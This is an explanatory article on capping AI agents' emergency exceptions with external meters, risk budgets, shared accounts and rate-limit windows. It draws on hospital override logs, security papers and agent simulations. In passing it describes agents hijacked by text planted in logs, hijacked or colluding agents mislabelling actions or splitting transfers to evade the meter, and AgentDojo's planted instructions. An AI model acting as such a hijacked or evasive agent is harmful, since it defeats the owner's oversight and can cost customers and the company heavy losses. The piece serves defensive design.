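# Budgets and rate limits on AI agents' use of emergency exceptions

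## What an emergency exception is and why it might be capped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software, such as reading logs, changing settings or running scripts. Whoever deploys an agent usually limits what it may do without asking anyone (its ordinary limits). An emergency exception is one occasion on which the agent exceeds its ordinary limits without prior approval because of an urgent threat. A company that permits such exceptions may still want to limit how many the agent can use, how quickly it can use them, or how much total harm they can do. Few researchers have tested such limits on AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from older work on computer access, much of it in hospitals, and from economics and the law of emergency powers.

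Suppose a hosting company leaves an agent in charge of its servers overnight. The agent is allowed to restart machines but not to cut off a customer's network, since that would take the customer's whole business offline. An intruder breaks into one customer's machines and begins to spread to others, reaching a new one every few minutes. Restarts don't help, because the intruder has working passwords and logs straight back in. The engineer on call doesn't answer. Cutting off the first customer's network would probably stop the spread, but the agent doesn't have permission.

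Computer security has a standard device for this situation called break-glass access, an override that a user can invoke in an emergency and that someone reviews afterwards. Here the user would be the agent. The owner (the person or organisation that sets the agent's limits and answers for it) is the hosting company, which would have to explain the outage to its customer. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio says that the organisation that switched an agent on is responsible for what it does, and that "the vendor is never the answer". The article also reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with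 nobody checking its work.

A budget is an allowance for exceptional actions that shrinks with each use. The company might allow its agent three network cut-offs a month. An exception's charge is the amount it takes from the budget. Here every cut-off has a charge of one, but charges can also vary with the harm an action might do. A rate limit caps uses within a period, such as one an hour. A budget of three a month alone would let the agent cut off three customers within a minute, while a limit of one an hour alone would allow 720 cut-offs in a thirty-day month. Both need a meter, which is trusted software outside the agent that tracks the remaining balance and blocks any exception that would exceed it.

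The meter has to sit outside the agent because the agent may be compromised. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a security design for agents that run servers under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters of machines. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. One line planted in a log file can be enough to give an attacker that control, since the agent reads logs and may treat their text as instructions. The design therefore enforces the agent's limits in the surrounding infrastructure. One sample policy stops agents from deleting a workload or scaling it down to zero copies, even if an agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the usual gateway. The paper reports no measurements, so its support is limited to security reasoning, but the same reasoning applies to a balance of emergency exceptions, which would offer no protection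 if a hijacked agent could edit it.

An emergency budget caps an agent's use of authority beyond its ordinary limits, whatever the computing cost. It is easy to confuse with the more common cap on the resources an agent consumes. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends limits on consumption per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, along with caps on tool calls. These aim to stop an agent in a loop from running up a bill, much of which comes from tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. But cutting off a customer's network may take only one tool call and a fraction of a cent's worth of tokens, so an agent could take every customer offline while staying well inside its spending cap.

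### The argument from bounded loss

The case for a cap begins with the fact that the owner cannot know in advance when an exception will be justified. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) makes this case for human employees. The people who write access rules lack the knowledge that staff have about their own tasks, so any fixed policy only approximates what staff will need. Likewise, the hosting company cannot list beforehand every night on which cutting off a customer would be right, and at three in the morning it cannot check the agent's claim that tonight is one of them. If it could, it would approve or refuse the action itself, and no exception would be needed. The agent may also make a false claim in good faith, because it mistook a routine backup for an intrusion or because an outsider planted the evidence.

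Review happens after the customer has already lost a night's business, and often much later than the next morning. Salim and colleagues cite a Verizon report of the time in which more than 70% of data breaches were discovered only weeks after they happened. Review also needs a complete record. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

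The owner can, however, limit the possible loss in advance. If the budget allows *N* exceptions a month and each can cost at most *L*, the month's loss from exceptions is at most *N* × *L*. With three cut-offs a month and a worst case of €20,000 each (invented figures), the company would lose at most €60,000 a month, even if the agent were wrong every time or an intruder were steering it.

Salim and colleagues derive their version of the bound by assigning each user a hidden "type" between 0 (benevolent) and 1 (malicious). The damage from a task depends on both the task and the user's type. Since the owner does not know the type, the model sets the task's cost to the highest cost across all possible types. A limited budget then bounds the damage from any user, whatever their type. For example, an employee who is able to open many database records can copy only as many as his budget covers.

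The bound holds only if *L* exists. Somebody can estimate the worst case of cutting off a network for a night, but there may be no useful figure for deleting the backups or giving the agent wider permissions, and even a budget of one such action is too large. Those actions belong under a ceiling, a set of actions that no budget permits. The bound also doesn't cover harm the agent does within its ordinary limits. Podala Narasimha lists among the threats a repair loop that repeatedly restarts or rescales machines. An agent that may restart servers freely could do this all night without using its emergency budget.

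More seriously, *N* × *L* leaves out the harm that results when the meter blocks an exception. If a fourth real intrusion occurs in the same month, the agent cannot stop it, and nothing in the argument limits the damage. A cap limits the losses from false emergencies, which would otherwise be open-ended, but some real emergencies may go unanswered. Whether total losses fall depends on how often each kind of emergency occurs, which *N* and *L* don't determine.

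### What happened in Norwegian hospitals

The main evidence on exceptions without a cap comes from hospital records in Norway. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when it is unclear whether to allow it. Hospitals tend to grant it, because a doctor who cannot open a record may harm the patient. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, describes two overrides for this. The general one, *aktualisering*, lets staff open a record that the normal rules would keep closed to them if they give a reason. The other, *nødrettstilgang*, is for true emergencies.

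*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. According to Hystad, who cites Rostad's 2009 account, the study covered one month of use at eight hospitals in Central Norway, all using the DocuLive record system from Siemens. In that month staff used the general override 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record accesses. Salim and colleagues, citing the same research, report that about 74% of staff had permission to override a refusal and that staff had opened 54% of the month's active records through an exception. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

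They also found it infeasible to audit the log for misuse. A month with 54,096 overrides has about 1,800 a day. Reading them all at two minutes each would occupy eleven people full time, and two minutes is not long to judge whether a nurse needed a particular record that evening. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also found that a full audit of the override log was infeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

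Many of the entries gave reviewers only a stock or uninformative reason. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the people who used the override most did not choose their reason deliberately. Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) examined four hospital trusts in 2014 and found similar problems. According to its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, the record systems accepted any word or character as a reason. St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it made about ten log checks a year. Oslo University Hospital, with more than 100 million record accesses a year, mostly checked the logs of prominent people and of patients who had raised a suspicion. All four trusts told the auditors that their methods were unsuited to finding staff who snooped.

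The 17% figure, however, covers everyday use of the general override, not emergencies. At the same eight hospitals in the same month, staff used the true emergency override 67 times, although it had no quota. One person could read 67 entries in an afternoon, and Helse Bergen, one of the four trusts in the 2014 audit, did review its emergency log every month. Emergency use may have stayed low partly because the general override was available and easier to use. Without it, staff might have logged some of the general override's 54,096 uses as emergencies.

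All this could also mean that the ordinary rules were too tight. Where staff had given informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg saw ways to meet the same needs without an exception. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the course of a patient's care, which is often unpredictable. In a survey of 395 health workers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing their tasks. If the rules were too tight, a cap would have been a poor remedy, because one low enough to make review practical would have blocked tens of thousands of accesses a month, many of them probably made for good reasons. But wider ordinary access risks more misuse. In the same survey, 17.6% admitted that they had at least once read a record with no professional reason. Nobody knows how many of the 54,096 overrides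 were needed and how many were misuse, because nobody could audit the only log that could show it.

The hospitals' logs are good evidence that review breaks down as the number of exceptions grows. They are only weak evidence that a cap would have worked better, because the hospitals had no cap to compare with and their users were people with careers to lose, not AI agents. The logs still give the hosting company a reason to check how often its agent invokes the exception before setting a cap. If the agent tries to cut off a customer every night, either its ordinary limits are wrong or its alarm is faulty, and a cap won't fix either problem.

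### What an owner can choose

The strictest policy allows agents no exceptions. Podala Narasimha's sample policy does this for deletions, requiring the agent to propose the change and leave it to the normal review. In the hosting company's case, the agent would keep calling the engineer while the intruder spread.

Under a capped policy, similar to what Salim and colleagues proposed for human staff, the agent can cut off the network immediately, as long as it has emergency budget left. Each time it does, a meter deducts from that budget, and someone reviews the decision in the morning.

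An owner can also leave exceptions uncapped and rely on strict review. The information-security code for Norwegian health care, as Hystad describes it, requires hospitals to follow up every use of the emergency override as a deviation from the rules. Such scrutiny can also deter legitimate access. In the survey of 395 health workers, 5.1% had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show that they had opened it. Hospital data cannot establish whether the prospect of review would restrain an AI agent at all, or make it too cautious.

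Software may at least make review possible at volumes too large for the hospitals' manual checks. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record accesses for departures from normal use. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. But because such a program flags unusual actions, it can also flag justified actions in a real emergency, which are unusual too.

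## What each exception costs and who is charged

The hosting company's allowance of three exceptions a month is simple because every exception is the same action. Suppose the company also lets its agent restart a payment server that is normally off limits, and delete a customer's database while a thief is copying it. A restart costs at most €200 in lost sales, a cut-off €20,000 and a deletion €500,000 (all invented figures). Three deletions in a month could then cost €1.5 million, while three restarts would use up the same allowance for at most €600. Changing the number doesn't solve this, because twenty exceptions would leave plenty for restarts but also permit twenty deletions, and even a single exception could allow a €500,000 loss.

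Pricing the actions avoids this problem. If each exception's charge is the most it could cost, a monthly budget of €60,000 covers 300 restarts, three cut-offs, or a mix of the two, but never a deletion. But somebody has to estimate every action's maximum cost in advance, and an estimate that is too low allows more harm than the owner intended. If the possible exceptions are few and similar, a simple limit on their number may work just as well.

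The owner must also decide which budget each exception is charged to. If the company runs forty agents, each with a monthly budget of €60,000, it has accepted a possible loss of €2.4 million a month, perhaps without noticing, and one widespread intrusion could cause much of that loss in one night. A shared budget would cap the total at whatever the company chose, but one agent could then spend what another needs.

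### Risk tokens and lines of credit

Work on government secrets produced an early scheme in which access draws on a limited risk budget. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, criticised the government's classification system as so rigid that people worked around it. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes the panel's alternative, in which the government would first decide how many secret and top-secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share information more widely until the risk reached that level. A tolerance of zero would stop all operations, because every operation carries some risk.

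JASON attached risk to each act of access, not to the document alone. In an example that The Washington Times (2004) quotes, showing a cleared person a classified document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. The panel measured such risks in tokens (unrelated to a language model's tokens). One token was the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. As summarised in *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007), the scheme would charge the person who wanted access its risk multiplied by the damage it could do. The government could then limit the total expected harm by limiting the number of tokens it issued.

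Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, objected that JASON had given no method for calculating what a token was worth, and they proposed one. In traditional multi-level security, documents have sensitivity levels, people have clearance levels, and nobody may read above their own level. The fuzzy version replaces that rule with an estimate of risk: the probability that the reader leaks the document multiplied by the damage a leak would do. Below a "soft boundary", the system allows access without charge. Above a "hard boundary", it refuses access whatever the reader's budget. In between, it allows access and charges the reader for the part of the risk above the soft boundary. Each person has a line of risk credit for these charges, and the organisation sets the credit lines so that their total does not exceed the most risk it is willing to take.

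With the paper's sample settings, the charge rises steeply with the document's level. The model first computes a temptation index, 10<sup>*d*</sup> / (11 − *s*), where *s* is the document's level and *d* is the number of levels by which it exceeds the reader's clearance. An S-shaped curve then converts the index into the probability of a leak. For a reader with clearance 5, that probability is about 6% for a level-5 document, 27% for level 6 and almost 100% for level 7. The damage from a leak also rises tenfold with each level. Leaving aside a second probability in the model that covers accidental leaks, multiplying probability by damage gives an expected loss of about 5,600 units at level 5, 269,000 at level 6 and 10 million at level 7, whereas a plain count would record one document in each case.

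Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are guesses and require only that a riskier access gets a higher probability than a safer one. The right order is enough for deciding which of two requests to refuse, but a budget adds charges together, so their size matters too. If every estimate is half of what it should be, the organisation takes on roughly twice the risk it meant to. Because the charges are expected losses, they also add up to the average loss over many months, and the loss in a particular month can be far worse.

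Molloy and colleagues reply that a limit on tokens still bounds the harm when the risk estimates are inaccurate, and that every access rule rests on guesses anyway. But the limit only bounds harm as measured in tokens. If a token represents three times the harm its issuer assumed, the bound is three times as high, and nobody knows it. In their simulation, letting employees trade tokens balanced benefit and risk better than distributing tokens equally or by trustworthiness. Lacking real data on leaks, they invented the risks and damages, and their estimated risks were always within one standard deviation of the true ones. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well a token system works when the risk estimates are badly wrong.

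### The intern with 200 units

Salim and colleagues applied the idea to role-based access control, which gives people permissions through roles such as nurse or administrator. In their 2013 model, every access has a price, even for ordinary work, and the old permission rules affect only that price. Pricing starts from the task's worst-case cost. If a privacy breach brings a fine of 2 units per record, a query that returns up to ten records has a maximum cost of 20, and one that returns up to a hundred has a maximum of 200.

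Two adjustments follow. The first makes a task dearer when someone performs it through a powerful role, to encourage people to use the weakest role that will do. If *C* is the task's maximum cost and *W* is the sum of the maximum costs of all the tasks in the role, the price is

*C* + *W*/*C* − 1

(apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The second adjustment multiplies the price by a number greater than 1 (*φ* in the paper) if the user does not hold the role at all.

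The paper's example is a hospital intern with 200 units to spend in a week and a *φ* of 5. He holds two roles, with weights of 20 and 10, and both include a task that costs 10. The price is 10 + 10/10 − 1 = 10 through the lighter role, so he can perform the task 20 times a week. It is 10 + 20/10 − 1 = 11 through the heavier role, so he can perform it 18 times, though the paper gives 15, apparently by mistake. He also wants to perform a task that costs 5 and belongs only to a role he lacks, which has a weight of 15. The base price is 5 + 15/5 − 1 = 7, and multiplying by *φ* raises it to 35, which matches the paper's figure. His weekly budget would cover five such exceptions if he did nothing else.

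Five exceptions would use up 175 of his units but could do at most 25 units of harm, while his 20 ordinary tasks could do the full 200. The multiplier makes the budget much stricter about exceptions than about routine work, on the assumption that a person acting outside his role is more likely to be misusing the system. Salim and colleagues would vary it with the circumstances. A doctor who opens the records of a patient's parents to look for a genetic cause would get a much lower multiplier than a finance manager who did the same. For combinations of roles that nobody should hold together, the multiplier is infinite, which amounts to a ceiling. The figure of 5 is only an illustration, and the assumption behind it is doubtful in an emergency, when even a well-behaved agent needs permissions it doesn't have.

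An owner would need to fix a flaw in the role surcharge before using it. The rule adds a plain ratio, *W*/*C*, to a cost, so the result depends on the unit of account. If the hospital restated all its costs in hundredths of a unit, the 5-unit task would cost 500 and its role would weigh 1,500. The price before the multiplier would be 502 instead of 700, and the surcharge would fall from 40% to 0.4% of the task's cost, even though the task was the same.

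The administrator bases the budget on the work they expect from the user. For each task in each of the user's roles, they multiply the task's price by the number of times the user should need it in the period, then add up the results. If there is evidence about the user's conduct, the total is multiplied by (1 − *β*), where *β* is the estimated probability that the user is malicious. A *β* of 0.1 would cut the intern's 200 units to 180.

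This formula makes no allowance for emergencies, so an exception that uses 35 units leaves the intern with 165, enough for 16 of his 20 routine tasks. Conversely, somebody who has to move thousands of patient records to a new system needs a large budget, and could use it for exceptions instead. The fuzzy model avoids both problems because it charges only for the excess over the soft boundary. For an AI agent whose ordinary limits already work, a similar separate budget for emergencies seems the better choice, since the agent could still respond to an intrusion after a busy week.

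Salim and colleagues left testing their model to future work. The nearest experiment is in Liu, Wang and Camp's *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*. They asked 40 students to find five screensavers on the web and warned them whenever they were about to open a risky site. Twenty students saw only the warnings, and went ahead after 81 of 104. The other twenty also had a budget of risk points. Opening a risky site used up 10 to 20 points, unused points raised their pay from $10 towards $20, and anyone who ran out got nothing. This group went ahead after 11 of 106 warnings and took only 15 seconds longer over the whole task.

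The difference is large, but the second group faced a price, a reward and a penalty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The prices were also random, so the experiment did not test whether accurate prices steer people towards safer choices. An AI agent earns no pay, and the only part of this arrangement that certainly applies to it is the meter's refusal once the points are gone.

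### Charging for the loss that remains

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a budget designed specifically for AI agents, which charges for the loss that remains after the owner has done everything possible to undo an action. If a hosting company has a recent backup, it may need a few hours to recover from a deleted database, but without one the customer's data is gone. In the paper's own example, a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract may have the same face value but leave very different losses once the buyer has tried to back out.

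Nobody knows the remaining loss in advance, so they charge a high quantile of it. In their simulation this is the 95th percentile, which the loss should exceed only one time in twenty. This charge falls between the expected loss used in the 2007 model and the maximum used in the 2013 model. Charging the maximum gives the firmest bound but uses up the budget on disasters that rarely happen, while charging the expected loss allows more work but gives no protection against a bad month.

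Charging a quantile of the cost can also badly understate it. Suppose that cutting off a customer costs €1,000 nineteen times out of twenty and €20,000 the twentieth time. The average cost is €1,950 and the maximum is €20,000, but the 95th percentile is only €1,000, because the expensive case lies just beyond it. At that charge, twenty cut-offs would take €20,000 from the budget but cost €39,000 on average. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value-at-risk, the finance term for this measure, does not always add up sensibly across several risks. They mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst cases. In this example, it would charge €20,000 for each cut-off.

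Some losses don't convert into money, so for these the paper suggests a charge with several parts, such as money, lost data and downtime. The hosting company could then stop an agent that had used up its downtime allowance, even if it had plenty of money left. The simulation did not test this.

The meter sets the charge without relying on the agent's description of the action, because a hijacked agent could describe a non-refundable payment as refundable to lower the charge. Instead, the meter identifies each action from the tool called and the request's address and form, then looks up the charge. If it can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge among the categories that fit. This protection depends on the list of charges being right, so the owner has to trust the people who write and check it.

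The meter reserves the charge before the action, as a hotel puts a hold on a guest's card. It confirms the charge if the action goes ahead and releases the money if the agent cancels. Without the reservation, two agents could each see the same €20,000 left in a shared budget and each spend it on cutting off a customer.

The meter checks three nested accounts: one for the agent, one for the workflow (a job that several agents may share) and one for the whole organisation. The action goes ahead only if all three have room for the charge. If the hosting company's agent has €20,000 left and its workflow has €50,000, but the company has only €5,000, the meter blocks the cut-off. Reserving and confirming a charge across all three levels took a median of 2.6 microseconds, but this was measured in the memory of a single machine, without the disk writes or network traffic that a dependable meter would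 need.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, had already proposed a simpler irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call gets a score between 0 and 1, and an agent whose total reaches its budget pauses until a person authorises it to continue. In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each but share a group budget of 25, so the group can run out while individual drones still have points left. Because a drone pauses only after its total reaches the limit, its last action can take it over. For example, a drone at 4.9 could take an action that scores 1 and end at 5.9. Reserving the points before each action would prevent this. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler add that simple sums suit a few closely supervised agents better than a large fleet whose losses may all rise together.

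### Fifty buyers and one budget

To test the shared account, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent is a random process that proposes orders, not a language model. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order and has its own rate limit. For 50 of the day's 1,000 steps, a warning of rising prices makes every agent 100 times more likely to propose a purchase. The agents propose about 125 purchases during the warning and about 24 in the rest of the day. A typical order is worth around $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average.

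With only individual limits, every purchase went through, and losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%. The meter charges 52 cents for each dollar of an order, which is the 95th percentile of the loss, but the average loss is 25 cents. Losses therefore settled at about 48% of the tolerance when the shared budget was full.

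A shared budget lets any agent with a reason to buy use what the others leave. If the company had instead divided its tolerance equally among the agents, each would have had $5,000, which is less than the $7,800 charge for a typical $15,000 order. Most agents could not have placed even one such order, even on a quiet day when much of the company's tolerance was unused.

The overshoot grew with the number of agents. With individual limits, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, 200 overshot it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 by a factor of 48, while the shared budget held at every size. The factor of 48 is so large mainly because the study kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the company grew, and twenty times as many agents behaving the same way lose twenty times as much. A company that raised its tolerance in proportion to its fleet would still overshoot by a factor of about 2.4. But fleets can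 grow faster than anyone revises the limits, and individual limits would not alert the owner to this.

The meter has to act before losses occur. When a circuit breaker stopped all purchases once losses reached the tolerance, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if it detected them instantly and 2.2 times if it detected them 50 steps late. The meter also has to measure value. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the individual limits, but only $459,000 past the shared budget. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut that to $200,000, and the overall limit held even with 40 agents colluding.

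The shared budget provided protection but also blocked some purchases. A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine orders before the alarm but only 14% of orders during it. Half that budget still let through 93% of routine orders. Larger budgets let through more orders during the alarm, but the risk of overshooting rose beyond one and a half times the tolerance. At twice the tolerance, up to a third of the runs overshot. Orders after the alarm fared worst because the budget was empty and they had to wait for the next refill.

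When the budget reset in each of three periods, a campaign that spread its purchases across them got 72% of its orders through. A single budget for the whole stretch, set at one and a half times the tolerance, did not solve this, because it either shut the work down or made no difference.

Sub-budgets worked better than a common account alone. When a rogue workflow drew on the common account, a compliant workflow sharing it completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%, and the company stayed within its overall limit.

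The last remedy was to let an authority approve extra purchases after the budget ran out, up to 50 in each period. This restored 93% of the orders after the alarm and added $75,000 of exposure. The authority's approval creates a separate allowance with its own record instead of enlarging the ordinary budget, so a reviewer can tell approved risk from unapproved risk. But the study counts a run as an overshoot only if unapproved losses exceed the tolerance, so a careless authority could approve any amount without causing a run to be counted as an overshoot.

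All these purchases were within the agents' ordinary limits, so the study did not test emergency exceptions. The same arithmetic applies to them, though. An intrusion that spread to forty customers could lead forty agents to each cut off a network within the same few minutes, all well within their own budgets. The simulation also suggests that a shared emergency budget would allow the first few cut-offs and block the rest, even if they were justified. Blocking purchases is mostly a benefit in a price panic, but blocking a cut-off may let the intruder move on to the next customer.

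### When the prices are wrong

The meter guarantees only that total charges stay within the budget. Whether losses also stay within it depends on how the charges are set, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several kinds of mispricing. When every charge was half its proper value, 32% of runs overshot the tolerance. Doubling the budget gave a similar result, because it lets through the same purchases as halving the charges. When every charge was four times its proper value, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through. Overcharging is easier to notice because people complain about refused orders, whereas undercharging causes no trouble until the losses arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that an owner who is unsure should charge too much. That is sound advice for purchases, but in an emergency overcharging can also harm people by blocking exceptions they need.

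On a mixture of refundable and final orders, charging each type its own correct price let through 1.8 times as much value as charging every order its full face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best single rate for all types. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike, so an owner whose agent has only one or two similar emergency powers would gain little from elaborate pricing. False labels were far more damaging. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and 77% of the runs overshot.

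The most awkward failure occurred without any false labels. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let the alarm that triggered the purchases also make them harder to undo, and the share that the company recovered fell from 75% to 25%. Each dollar of orders then lost 75 cents on average, but the meter still charged 52 cents. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although its accounts showed it safely within budget. The same thing may well happen in emergencies. A company that cuts off one customer can spare an engineer to reconnect it in the morning, but if it cuts off forty, the last may wait for days.

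Raising prices when the alarm begins helps only if the meter reacts almost at once. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step alarm, 39% of runs still overshot the budget, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never reacting. In the study, the agents propose about 25 purchases in ten steps. At $7,800 each, these take $195,000 out of a $250,000 budget, some of which has already gone on routine orders, so hardly any is left by the time the higher price applies. An owner who expects emergencies to come in clusters would do better to charge the higher price from the start, or to raise the charge with each further exception of the same kind.

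Even the favourable results depend on prices that no real owner would have, because the 52-cent charge is the 95th percentile of the same distribution from which the simulation drew its losses. The simulation can therefore show that the accounts add up and that individual limits don't control a total, but not that anyone could find the right prices for real actions, or how far off a careful estimate would be. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their results are optimistic about safety for this reason, and pessimistic about lost work because they left out refunds for cancelled actions.

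The estimate is harder because emergencies are rare. If the hosting company's agent cut off three customers every month for a year, the company would have 36 cases, and its 95th percentile would depend on the worst one or two. It might have no cases of deleting a database. Someone would then have to set the charge by judgement, as with the damage figures in the 2007 model, and the company would have to correct it after each use based on the exception's actual cost.

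### Do real agents act alike?

The simulation assumes that one event can push many agents into the same action. To see whether real agents do this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests: τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, and AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in material agents read while working. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had an outside effect, such as paying, deleting or sending something.

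Across 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, attempts at the same task ended in the same outside effects far more often than chance would explain, so the task determined what an agent did much more than the particular run did. In AgentDojo, 35 planted instructions had each appeared in at least 20 runs. On average, the same outside effect followed in 84% of the runs that shared an instruction, even though the agents were working on different tasks. The lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

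These were separate test runs, not a fleet in one company, and one might expect agents with the same task to act alike. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence because one planted sentence pushed agents with different tasks toward the same behavior. It supports a shared budget over separate ones, whether the common trigger is a real emergency or an attacker's text.

However, the test runs contain no information about losses. In the simulation, the shared budget worked well when many agents bought at once, but it failed when their purchases also became harder to undo. The test runs used invented customers and accounts, so they can't show how often those two conditions occur together.

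## How a budget runs down and refills

The effect of allowing an agent five network cut-offs a month depends on when the month begins. If the count resets on the first, the agent can cut off five customers on 31 March and five more on 1 April, making ten in two days. Outside leap years, it could cut off fifteen in the thirty days from 31 January to 1 March, which fall in three calendar months. Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, a guide for companies that run web services, describes the same flaw in limits on web traffic, where a client can double the intended rate by crowding its requests around the reset. Fixed periods remain common for web traffic because they are simple and use few computing resources.

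Emergency law can have the same flaw. Colombia's constitution (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, *Constitución en Inglés*) lets the president declare an economic, social or ecological emergency for up to thirty days at a time and ninety days in a calendar year. Because the yearly count restarts in January, the day limits alone would allow six emergencies in a row, from 3 October to 31 March.

A rolling window has no reset. Before each exception, the meter counts the uses in the previous thirty days and blocks the exception if there were already five. The Schengen countries switched to a rolling window for their limit on short visits. According to EJPD, the Swiss justice department, the old limit was 90 days in each 180-day period counted from a visitor's first entry, and from 18 October 2013 it became 90 days in any 180. Under the old rule, a visitor could come for one day, return for the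 last 89 days of the period, then re-enter and start another 90 days.

A rolling window still lets the agent use all five cut-offs in one night. They would then all return at the same time, so if the agent used all five on 3 March, it would have none until 2 April.

The meter should count uses exactly, which is practical because there are so few of them. Large web services often avoid exact counts because storing the time of every request takes a lot of storage. *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, by Desgats, describes the shortcut used by the network company Cloudflare. It keeps one count for the current period and one for the previous period, and assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spread. On 400 million web requests, it made the wrong decision for only 0.003%. Emergencies are not evenly spread, though. If the agent made five cut-offs on the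 last day of one month, the shortcut would count them as two and a half by the middle of the next and allow two more, although all five were only about two weeks old.

### Refilling a little at a time

A token bucket is a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. Suppose the hosting company's bucket holds two cut-offs and regains one every six days. The long-run average is still five in thirty days, but the agent can never make more than two in any two days. It can also never make more than seven in any thirty days, which is the two it had saved plus five refills.

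In general, the uses in any stretch of time are at most

capacity + refill rate × elapsed time.

Over any period, the agent can spend at most what the bucket held at the start plus what has flowed in since, and any refill that arrives when the bucket is full is lost. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the formal proof. Over two days the limit is 2 + 2/6, which allows two whole uses. Over thirty days it is 2 + 30/6, or seven uses. If each use causes a cut-off at the worst cost in the earlier example, €20,000, the loss in any thirty days is at most €140,000. The calendar rule allows a loss of €200,000 in two days.

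The bound holds only if the bucket fills continuously, with a third of a use after two days and a whole use after six. If the meter instead adds a whole use at midnight every sixth day, the agent can use the exception twice just before midnight and once more just after.

The bucket can run out on the first night with several emergencies. If an intruder reaches four customers before morning, a monthly allowance of five cut-offs is enough for all of them, but this bucket allows only two. Raising its capacity to five at the same refill rate would also cover that night, but would permit ten cut-offs in thirty days.

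A required wait between uses is stricter still. It works like a bucket with a capacity of one, so a six-day wait would block the second cut-off however fast the intruder was moving. The textbook chapter explains why fixed spacing can be too strict even for ordinary network traffic. If packets are due every millisecond and one arrives half a millisecond late, the rule delays the next one too, although the sender has kept to its average rate.

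All four rules below allow about five uses in thirty days on average.

| Rule | Most uses in two days | Most uses in thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Five per calendar month | 10 | 10 (15 around February) |
| Five in any thirty days | 5 | 5 |
| Bucket of two, one back every six days | 2 | 7 |
| Six days between uses | 1 | 6 |

An owner can also combine rules. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the example of a service that allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. The hosting company could add a ten-minute wait between cut-offs to its bucket of two. The agent could then make its second cut-off no sooner than ten minutes after the first, which gives the engineer a chance to intervene, and its third no sooner than six days after the first.

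### A power that works once

The strictest budget never refills. Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that stakes people's ether for them, set this kind of budget for its emergency pause. Holders of Lido's token govern it by votes that take days, so Lido's *GateSeal* let a small committee pause important parts of the system immediately, including withdrawals. Each GateSeal could be used only once, for a pause of at most 14 days, and expired within a year if unused. Lido could therefore state the worst that a compromised committee could do, which was to stop withdrawals for 14 days, or less if the token holders voted to resume them sooner.

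Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes one such seal, which needed three of six signatures to pause withdrawals for 11 days. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains that 11 days is twice the time governance needs to react, plus one day. The hosting company could set the length of a cut-off the same way, based on how long an engineer might take to get online on a bad night.

Replacing the seals every year took repeated votes. Lido called this burden an "inconvenience bomb" and intended it to push its members towards a permanent solution. By 2026 the committees had gone three years without triggering a seal, and the number of contracts that needed one was growing. The proposed successor, *CircuitBreaker*, kept the single-use limit but dropped the yearly replacement. One supporter also warned that if a seal expired before its replacement was in place, there would be no fast way to pause anything.

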